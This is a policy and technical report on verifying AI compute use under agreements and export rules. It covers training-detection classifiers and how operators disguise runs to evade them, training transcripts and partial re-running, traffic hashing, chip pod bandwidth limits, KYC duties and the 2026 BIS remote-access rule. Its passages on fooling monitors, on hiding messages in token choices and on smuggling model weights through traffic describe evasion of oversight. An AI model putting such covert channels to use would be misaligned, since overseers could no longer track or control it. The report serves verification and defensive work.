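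Power readings can also help account for computation directly, whatever its type. Every operation uses energy, so a site's total energy use puts an upper limit on how much computation it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) examines how well power readings can establish that limit.

Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make all these signals harder to fake. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are running a permitted job, and records their power draw and other readings as that job's signature. Afterwards, the inspector needs only the readings, and looks at the code again if they no longer match the signature. This is much stricter than an ordinary classifier, because a disguised training run has to look exactly like the job in the registry entry, not just unlike training.

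Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 with a very small language model. A monitor that had learned only from permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds. He did not test the monitor against an operator that adapts its disguise to evade it.

The weak point was the recordings. When Kimpson left one type of permitted work out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip did that work, so the verifier would notice the mistake. When the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training, and testing it with a known training job did not always reveal the fault. The verifier therefore has to be sure what code is running while making the recordings, and has to repeat the process after every major change to the models or software, which an AI company may make often.

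### If the evader knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari describe an evader with inside knowledge of the classifier as a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. This view is reasonable for a cloud company watching its tenants, because the company can keep its classifier secret and change it at any time.

Between rival states, the informed evader is probably the normal case. Neither government would let the other's secret program decide whether it had broken an agreement, so both would insist on examining the classifier first, and the evader would receive a copy. The relevant figure from the experiments is then 43–87%, not 98.2%. It could be lower, because both sides would also have to approve every retrained version, and the evader could adapt its disguise to each one before it was used. Disguises of this kind escaped detection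 up to 94% of the time before Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier against them.

One reply is that the two sides can publish the method but keep the sampling secret. If the operator does not know which chips the verifier will examine, or when, it has to keep up the disguise on every chip for the whole run. This would catch an operator that hides its training only during inspections, but not one whose disguise is convincing enough, and practical enough, to use all the time.

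Long runs also give the verifier many chances to detect disguised training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, their method caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of honest ones. A 145-day run would have to evade detection every day, although a disguise that works on the first day may well work on the second for the same reason.

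The other reply is that disguising a workload slows training or takes more compute, even for someone who knows exactly how the classifier works. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. In small-scale training experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that their best disguise required 93–267% more compute to produce an equally good model. If this held for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 chips, the run would take 280 to 530 days instead of 145. These overheads are higher than the 20% that Scher and Thiergart suggested, although an evader with more time and money might find a disguise with a lower overhead.

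Such a delay would badly hurt a company in a race, but a state could add more chips. With about 73,000 H100s instead of 20,000, it could still finish in 145 days, even with the largest of these slowdowns. A factor of two to four is far below the 100-fold delay that Scher and Thiergart have in mind for states. However, the disguised run would take up 134 to 255 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, and the operator would need false entries to cover all of them.

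## What evidence would make an entry hard to fake?

An operator who can disguise a training run from every sensor still has to write false entries to account for the chip-hours the run used. A verifier can make those entries much harder to invent by demanding enough information to repeat the declared job, then trying to reproduce it.

### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that operators keep a training transcript of every large run. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in the order the chips processed it, and saved checkpoints. The settings include the random seed, a number that determines the sequence a computer's random number generator produces. Training is nearly deterministic, so anyone with the transcript could in principle repeat the run and get almost the same model. As with the simpler registry entries, the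 operator gives hashes of all this material to the verifier in advance, so it can't rewrite the transcript later.

A transcript shows how a set of weights was trained, but not which chips were used or when. An operator could submit the transcript of a genuine run from last year while using the chips for something else this year. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that each chip's firmware (its built-in software) record a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. In a large run, each chip holds a different piece of the model, made up of millions or billions of numbers, so two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same piece. An inspector who reads a hash from a chip can demand the transcript of the run that produced those weights. The operator could tamper with the chip, but Shavit expects most tampering to cause damage that an inspector would notice.

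Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. Shavit considered a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Together, they would have about twice the computing power that Epoch AI estimates existed at the end of 2025. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching smaller runs would take more inspectors, roughly 2,300 for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

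These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit. A copy saved before the run reached the limit does not show that the run exceeded it, because the operator could have stopped there. The scheme also needs chips with secure firmware, which many existing chips lack. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to be exempt for now, because firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

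### Repeating part of a run

Repeating every run in full would cost as much computing as the original runs did. Partial re-running avoids this by testing only small segments:

1. The operator commits to the checkpoints, data and settings by sending their hashes.
2. The verifier picks segments of the run at random.
3. The operator sends each segment's opening checkpoint, data and settings to a secure facility.
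4. The facility trains from the opening checkpoint and compares the result with the closing one.

Scher and Thiergart trace this method to Shavit, to Choi and colleagues (2023) and to earlier work on "proof of learning". They also mention a test of whether a checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently. If the operator has substituted harmless data for the real data, the checkpoint should show no sign of having memorised the substitute.

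The spacing of the checkpoints determines how much computing each check takes. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took 145 days on 20,000 H100s, and a model with 500 billion weights had checkpoints of about 6 terabytes. If the operator saves one every hour, the checkpoints fill about 21 petabytes, and repeating the segment between two checkpoints takes 20,000 chip-hours. Three hundred checks would then use 6 million chip-hours, or 9% of the run's own total. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the checks would use only 1 million chip-hours, or 1.4%, but the checkpoints would fill 125 petabytes. At the hard-drive price that Cankaya and colleagues assume, €500 for 28 terabytes, this would raise the cost of storage from about €370,000 to €2.2 million. The extra cost seems well worth paying, since even 1 million chip-hours of checks would take a secure facility with 1,000 H100s six weeks.

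Nobody has proved that it is impossible to construct a false transcript that passes verification. Shavit calls it "plausible" that finding a second valid transcript for the same weights would be very difficult. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well the method would withstand a determined adversary, and think it may be impossible to know that a transcript is the only feasible one.

### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

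Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips divide long sums among many small processors, and different chips or software may add the parts in a different order. The resulting differences can grow over many training steps.

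A verifier can tolerate small mismatches, but a cheat can then exploit the tolerance. The alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, argues that this is feasible if the operator avoids calculations whose order depends on chance and records a few facts:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights;
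- how the chips divided the work;
- the software versions;
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

For inference, only the last of these, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. With this information, a different type of machine can imitate the original rounding in software. Cankaya has done this for a model with 4 billion weights, using an emulator that he has not yet optimised for speed. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gives reproducible results for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. This evidence is encouraging for inference, but exactly replaying a training run that used thousands of chips is a bigger job.

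### Why a later job cannot pass as a new run

Partial re-running alone would not catch the developer in the earlier example, who entered one run as 100 jobs. Every job would pass the check, because the developer left out only that each job started from the weights the previous one had saved.

Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring every new run to start from random weights generated from a known seed. The verifier can generate the same weights and compare them with the opening checkpoint. The first of the 100 jobs passes this check, but the second fails because it started from trained weights, which no seed will generate. The developer therefore has to declare the second job as a continuation of the first, and the verifier can add their operations together without relying on the customer's name for the model.

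The verifier also has to repeat the first segment of every supposedly new run. Otherwise, the developer could present random weights as the first checkpoint and the trained weights as the next one. Only one segment in each job would then be false, and a random sample might miss it. It would also help if the verifier chose the seed shortly before the run began, so that an operator could not submit an old transcript as a new run.

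Transcripts can also expose parallel splitting. If 23 groups of chips train one model under 23 names, they can all start from the same permitted random weights. But whenever they average their changes, each group's weights change in a way that training on its own data would not produce. Re-running the segment between the checkpoints before and after the exchange will not reproduce the recorded weights unless the group declares what it received from the others. If the groups exchange updates every 50 minutes and save checkpoints every ten minutes, one segment in five contains an exchange, so checking 300 random segments would cover about 60 exchanges.

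Scher and Thiergart say the verifier may also need a certified random process to set the order of the training data. They do not explain why, but an operator who can choose the order presumably has more ways to construct a false transcript.

Rules cannot require every training job to start from random weights, because companies routinely and lawfully adapt existing models. A workable rule might let a job start from any weights whose hash matches a registered run or an approved public model, and count the operations used to produce them. Models with unknown histories are harder to handle. A developer could partly train a model at an undeclared site, publish it under an invented name, and then finish training it at a declared site under the guise of adapting it. The rule also would not stop a developer from starting with random weights and training on text generated by an earlier, undeclared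 model, which would transfer some of that model's abilities without reusing its weights.

Shavit excludes small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing models from the scheme. He acknowledges that both can cause serious harm, but thinks policing them through hardware would mean monitoring what people do on their own computers.

### How many checks are enough?

If 1% of the entries are false and all entries are the same size, 300 random checks will include at least one false entry with a probability of

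1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

One detected violation may be enough, because Shavit and Cankaya both assume that a cheater wants to stay in the agreement and will break the rules only if it can keep looking innocent.

Real entries differ greatly in size, so it is better to sample chip-hours rather than entries. The table applies the same formula to the example site with 100,000 chips and 216 million chip-hours per quarter.

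| False share of the site's chip-hours | What it could hide | Chance that 300 checks include some of it | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 99.9% | 92 |
| 1% | A run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 95% | 299 |
| 0.32% | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 62% | 930 |
| 0.1% | A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 26% | 2,995 |

The odds depend on three conditions. The operator must finalise the record before the verifier chooses what to check, or it could repair the chosen entries. The record must cover every chip, because a sample cannot include chips that the operator left out. And each check must reliably detect a false entry. If checks detect only half of the false entries tested, the 95% falls to 78%.

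Checks also have to pass honest entries. If one honest entry in 1,000 fails for technical reasons, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one failure each time 300 entries are checked. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such failure as a violation. But if both sides get used to blaming the equipment, an operator who cheats can blame it too. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on increasingly intrusive inquiries that end by attributing each failure to error or malice, but he leaves the design of this procedure open.

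### Checking inference through recorded traffic

Inference does not change the weights, so it leaves no series of checkpoints for a verifier to reproduce. The verifier can instead check the answers that leave the data centre, using the traffic-hashing device designed by Cankaya and colleagues. For each answer the verifier picks, the operator sends the stored traffic, the model and the settings, including the random seed, to a secure facility. The facility reruns the request on the model and compares the new answer with the stored one.

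Each check takes little computing because the facility already has the declared answer. It can process the whole text at once and test whether the model would have chosen each token, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. The verifier can also recheck old traffic with better software, so a cheat who passes today's tests could later be caught by new ones.

An operator could hide messages in the technical fields of each data packet or in the timing of the packets, and hashing the traffic would not prevent this. The device therefore also overwrites the free fields with random numbers that both sides help generate, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

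Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated the device, using Python software that handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation could send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, about 8,000 times as much. The gap is less serious than it sounds because other researchers have already built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and a site could install many devices. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 should be able to hash traffic at the full speed.

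Storing a year's traffic from such a site would take at most about 1,260 petabytes, or €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues put this at under 1% of the data centre's cost and expect better data management to reduce it greatly.

The biggest leak they found is in the model's answers. A model often has several good choices for the next token, and an operator could choose among them to encode a secret message. Re-running the request with the declared seed exposes most of this. But if the verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences, about 0.1 bits per token can still get through. At a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model (about 500 billion weights at 16 bits each) in less than three days. Reproducing the rounding exactly would close most of this channel.

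Recorded traffic is weaker evidence about training, because the operator can keep all of a training run's results inside the building until the run finishes, and then use the model there. The verifier still needs compute accounting to show that the chips had no time for such a run.

Cankaya suggests two additions. The verifier could fill a machine's spare memory with random data and demand pieces of it at short notice. If a hidden model had replaced that data, the machine could not supply the pieces in time. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments on this. The verifier could also record traffic between the servers, where a training run is easier to see. Recording everything may be impractical because these internal networks carry so much data, so the equipment would probably have to take random samples.

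### Limits on connections between groups of chips

A verifier can also rely less on the operator's records by restricting what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into "pods" of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors and cameras could confirm that the cables and switches are in place without seeing any code or weights.

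The method relies on training needing to exchange far more data than inference. Scher and Thiergart calculated the rates for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. A pod answering users needs to receive at most about 85 kilobytes of text per second. A pod taking part in ordinary data-parallel training has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second, about 1.5 million times as much.

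They then allowed for training methods that exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the training traffic to about 13 megabytes per second. A limit of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second would therefore slow such a run about 100-fold while leaving enough room for text.

Later progress remains within this margin. Covenant-72B, the 2026 model trained over the internet, cut its traffic by a factor of about 4,400, compared with the 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. If the same saving applied to their example, the limit would slow training about 240-fold. They also found that if a cheat spread the layers of one very deep model over 128 pods, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's, even with 100-fold compression.

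A developer could avoid the slow connections by training inside a single pod, but that limits the size of the run. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would need 62 years for 10²⁶ FLOP and six years for 10²⁵. They could finish 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months, so keeping pods to this size would do little to enforce a limit that low.

The slow connections also hinder permitted work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. A cheat could try to exchange training updates during these openings. At Meta's pace of 6.2 seconds per step, about 28,000 steps would pass between exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments got results similar to ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, so a model trained with such long gaps would probably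 perform much worse. A switch that opened only for incoming data would be safer still, since loading a model requires no outgoing data.

The limits would slow image and video services more. A 1-megabyte image would occupy a pod's outgoing connection for eight seconds, and the pod might have dozens of users waiting. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Permitted training on more than 128 chips would need unrestricted clusters, which the verifier would have to check in another way. The limits also would not stop pods from generating synthetic training data, which needs no more bandwidth than other text.

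Physical security must rule out secret connections. Even a link as fast as a 5G phone's could let a pod join a distributed training run, so Scher and Thiergart consider enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

### Who gets to see the weights?

Connection limits require access to the building, while re-running a workload also requires the model's weights and code, and often its training data. A company would be reluctant to show these to its own regulator, and a government might count them among its most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore want the re-running done in a mutually trusted data centre that reveals only whether the entry was true.

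Such a facility would need computers that both sides trust, and rival states have little reason to trust each other's chips. A chip manufacturer can hide a fault that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the facility could partly make up for doubtful chips with strict rules, such as limiting how much data can leave and having staff live on site with little outside contact.

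Cankaya proposes replacing the mutually trusted chip with three small clusters, supplied separately by the operator, the verifier and a third party, in a sealed area inside the operator's own data centre. Each cluster receives the same data and repeats the same job. The result leaves the area only if all three results match, and the operator and the verifier both see exactly what leaves. The installation might fit into three racks.

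Each party also has to trust its own cluster, but fast AI chips are too complicated to check thoroughly. Cankaya therefore uses a small, simple device to control them. The device gives the chips the inputs but not the result that the operator declared, so a compromised chip has to do the calculation to get the right answer.

The operator still has to let its rival's machines process its weights. A leak that would be harmless elsewhere could matter a great deal in this room, where Cankaya says even a few bits may be consequential. A malicious machine could send one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. Guarding one such room would be hard, and the design calls for one in every monitored data centre if the data is never to leave the building.

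Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the room unnecessary. They let the operator show mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. Existing software took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. Only a sample of requests needs proof, so this may already be fast enough to be useful. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules. But current systems for language models reveal the model's architecture, and they work with whole numbers, so they do not reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips.

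### Progress since the 2024 estimates

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates of how long each mechanism would take to develop. The last column shows when each one would have been ready if serious work had started immediately.

| Mechanism | Estimated development time | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | Under 1 year | November 2025 |
| Random starting weights from a known seed | Under 1 year | November 2025 |
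| Connection limits using network equipment | 1–2 years | November 2025 to November 2026 |
| Partial re-running | 1–5 years | November 2025 to November 2029 |
| Mutually trusted data centre | 1–6 years | November 2025 to November 2030 |

By 2026, the clearest progress was in reproducing inference exactly, which both re-running and traffic checks need. Traffic recording had advanced from a general idea to a detailed design with a slow simulation. The secure facility was further behind. Cankaya's draft cites systems that nuclear inspectors developed to analyse warhead measurements and report only a pass or a fail, but it cites no finished equivalent for AI. He was still asking security specialists to find flaws in his plan, and had not settled how to install the rival machines or supply them with power securely.

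## What do know-your-customer rules require of compute providers?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require businesses to ask who their customers are, check the answers and keep a record. A compute provider can ask for documents when a customer opens an account, without seeing any weights or code, so finding out who rented a group of chips is much easier than proving what the chips did. Knowing who the customers are matters for split runs, because the 23 customers in the earlier example stayed under the throughput cap only as long as nobody knew they had the same owner.

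### The model from banking

A US bank must collect a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify them. Since 2018, when the customer is a company, it has also had to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it. The bank needs to understand what the account is for, so that it can notice unusual activity and report it to the Treasury. The rules on structuring depend on these checks, because a bank can add up a customer's payments only if it knows which payments are that customer's.

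The ownership test can miss every owner of a company. If five partners each own 20%, none reaches the 25% threshold, so the bank has to identify only the person in control.

Compute providers could copy banks' checks on identity and ownership fairly directly. Watching for unusual activity is harder, because a bank sees the amount and destination of every payment, while a provider often sees only that a customer has rented some chips.

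### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government apply know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out AI chips. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies that could not legally buy those chips could rent them.

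The scheme would apply to customers whose total number of operations exceeds a threshold. Providers could calculate each customer's total from that customer's bills. Egan and Heim want the threshold set high enough to exempt developers who are not working on frontier models, and want the government to revise it as training becomes more efficient. They leave inference out of the scheme.

A threshold in total operations makes it hard to decide when to check a customer. Banks do their checks at the start, but a compute provider may not know then how much compute a customer will use. It would have to judge from the size of the order, or keep a running total and do the checks before the customer reaches the threshold.

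Providers would gather identity information, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match "high-risk" profiles written by the government. The government could also order them to refuse service to particular customers. Egan and Heim recognise that customers could evade the threshold, and they want providers to work together to prevent this. They therefore ask the government to explain what competitors may tell each other without breaking antitrust law.

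Egan and Heim suggest the same kind of record-keeping for large technology companies that use their own chips, but leave the details to further research.

They oppose a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. In their view, a ban would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to rely on its own technology. A rental is also easier to control than a sale, because the provider can see how much the customer uses and can end its access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. This argument is weaker once a training run finishes, because the customer then has the weights and keeps them even if the provider ends the rental.

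### From hackers to training runs

The first US attempt at such rules was a response to foreign hacking, not AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks and abandoning them before investigators could trace who was responsible. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Executive Order 13984).

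President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the plan to AI. It directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose its own definition, the order defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster above a certain size. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would also have to verify their customers.

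Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule in January 2024. For each foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect:

- the name and address, and for a company also its place of incorporation and its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the time of each visit.

A beneficial owner was someone who held at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it, much as in banking. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. These duties were much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. They had no minimum amount of compute, so they would have covered a foreigner renting one small server as well as a company renting thousands of AI chips.

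US providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran equivalent checks, and stop dealing with any that did not. Otherwise, a customer could have avoided the checks by buying the same service through a foreign reseller.

The proposed reports on training would have covered more than the customer's identity. Within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's order could lead to the training of a covered model, the provider would have had to give Commerce the customer's details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the measures protecting the weights. Such a report would have resembled a registry entry, but only large training runs by foreign customers would have required one. A customer could also have avoided the report by declaring training as inference, unless the provider had its own reasons for suspicion.

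Commerce accepted comments until the end of April 2024 and seems not to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which had instructed Commerce to require the training reports and the duties for resellers. Order 13984 stayed in force, so Commerce could still require the basic identity checks. Instead, the government took its next major step through export law.

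### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had long treated rented computing differently from exported hardware. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, renting them abroad became the obvious alternative. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

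The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to end this. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and comments are due by 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts as Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For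 Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the embargoed places "Restricted Countries", which also include Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba.

The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips concerned. TPP measures how powerful a chip is. Above the threshold, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides each licence application case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

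It also covers chips already installed. If a data centre starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau counts the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that export law already controls. An operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips, and American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

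Data centres inside the United States seem to fall outside this part of the rule. The Bureau's summary refers to overseas data centres, and export law defines an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. A provider that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company may therefore face more legal difficulty if the chips are in Malaysia than if they are in Virginia. The January 2024 proposal would have covered the Virginia rental, at least by requiring the provider to identify the customer.

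Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but for these exempt shipments the supplier must send the Bureau monthly reports with details of the products. Those reports resemble a chip registry more than a workload registry.

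### What a supplier has to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which could give suppliers a reason not to ask questions. The rule addresses this in two ways.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A supplier that ignores strong signs that a customer is Chinese therefore cannot defend itself by saying that nobody told it.

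According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier must also obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether restricted owners directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a refusal slightly less strictly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

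This should stop data centres from refusing to answer, but it gives them a reason to lie. A data centre that submits plausible false documents is better off than one that submits nothing, unless the hardware supplier has other grounds for doubt. The supplier may never see the data centre's accounts, so it is less able to detect the lie than the provider in the earlier examples, which had its own meters and bills.

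The questions also cover customers' customers. Suppose a Singapore software company with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s and trains a model for a Chinese manufacturer. The software company's ownership raises no concern, but the computing is "for" a Chinese company and so counts towards the threshold. Holland & Knight quote the Bureau's explanation that computing "for" a restricted company includes cases where the customer trains models for that company, takes part in such training, or provides models to it.

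To apply this, the data centre has to find out what its tenant is training and who will receive the model, which a list of owners doesn't show. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information.

A supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must tell the recipient that switching them to a restricted use later would require one. The recipient then can't easily claim it didn't know the rule.

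Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one by then may face restrictions on future exports. Applying by the deadline is not enough, so meeting it also depends on how quickly the Bureau works. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

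A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. The highest result across number lengths counts, so switching to shorter numbers does not bring an H100 under the threshold.

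At a TPP of about 15,800 per chip, the 12 million threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which matches the calculation if the H100's speed is rounded up to 1,000 trillion operations per second. For the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is about 330 chips.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is enough for the following training runs:

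| Size of training run | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (Covenant-72B) | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 38 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 12.5 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 10.4 years |

A company that stayed just under the threshold at a single site would need about ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than four years even at the chips' peak speed. The threshold is therefore very low if the aim is to prevent frontier training. WilmerHale point out that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which never took practical effect, would have allowed low-volume orders more than twice as large without a licence. But the Bureau also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, for which a few hundred chips can be useful. Under an international limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be much too high, since a company just below it could break the limit in under six weeks.

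Unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, this one measures capacity and ignores time. A Chinese company could use 740 H100s for two years, performing about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, without its provider needing a licence. If the company instead rented 20,000 H100s for one hour, it would perform about 650 times fewer operations, but the provider would apparently need a licence. Capacity is easier to check, because a supplier can compare an order for chips with the threshold before anyone has used them, but it is a worse guide to what a customer could train.

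### When do several sites count as one?

A Chinese company could rent 740 H100s at each of 27 data centres, for a total of 19,980 chips, almost exactly the number in the earlier example of a 145-day run. Each site would supply about 11.7 million TPP, just below the threshold. Together, they would supply about 316 million, 26 times the threshold.

The sites' capacity counts together if they are "linked data centers". Holland & Knight describe these as separate sites with a physical or digital connection that lets them operate as a single pooled resource. Morrison Foerster add that such sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The test is how the sites work together, not who owns them or who rents from them. Applied to the 27 sites, it seems to give these results:

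- If one provider manages all the sites as a single pool, their capacity counts together.
- If one provider runs them separately, it probably doesn't, even though the provider knows that the same customer is using all of them.
- If different providers own them and the customer runs an unrelated job at each, it doesn't.
- If different providers own them and the customer trains one model across all of them, the answer is unclear.

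In the last case, the sites may not legally count as linked, even though they share a workload over a digital connection, because the customer created that connection and the data centres themselves do not pool chips or move work between them. Even if they do count as linked, each provider sees only its own 740 chips and some outgoing traffic. With updates as small and infrequent as Covenant-72B's, both the provider and the company that sold it the chips could honestly not know that other sites are involved.

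It is also unclear whether different customers' use of a single site is counted separately or added together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in its explanation to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that the threshold applies to each customer separately, but WilmerHale describes a combined total for the companies covered by the rule. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s at the site, their combined use would exceed the threshold on WilmerHale's reading, while on the other reading each start-up would be far below it.

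An older rule makes it harder to spread work across small sites. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company with headquarters in China. The Bureau now says this includes chips for a data centre of any size where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. The company in the example would therefore need sites with at least 1,480 H100s each to keep its 740 chips from being a majority.

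### Objections

The main legal objection is that Congress may not have given the Bureau enough authority. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents chips receives none of these, as the Bureau used to say. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to remote access, apparently because the Bureau thought it needed the additional power. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but the bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

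The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That seems reasonable for new shipments, since export law has long let the government refuse a licence because of how a buyer will use the goods. The argument is weaker when a foreign company rents chips it already owns to a different customer, because only the service changes, and the Bureau had said it did not regulate the service.

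Companies also object to the Bureau applying its interpretation to past conduct. The Bureau reads the 2023 rule as covering remote users with a majority of a site's computing, so it wants companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". The Bureau's reading covers only buyers and majority users, so it is narrower than a ban on all rentals, but a company that relied on the advisory opinions had little reason to expect it.

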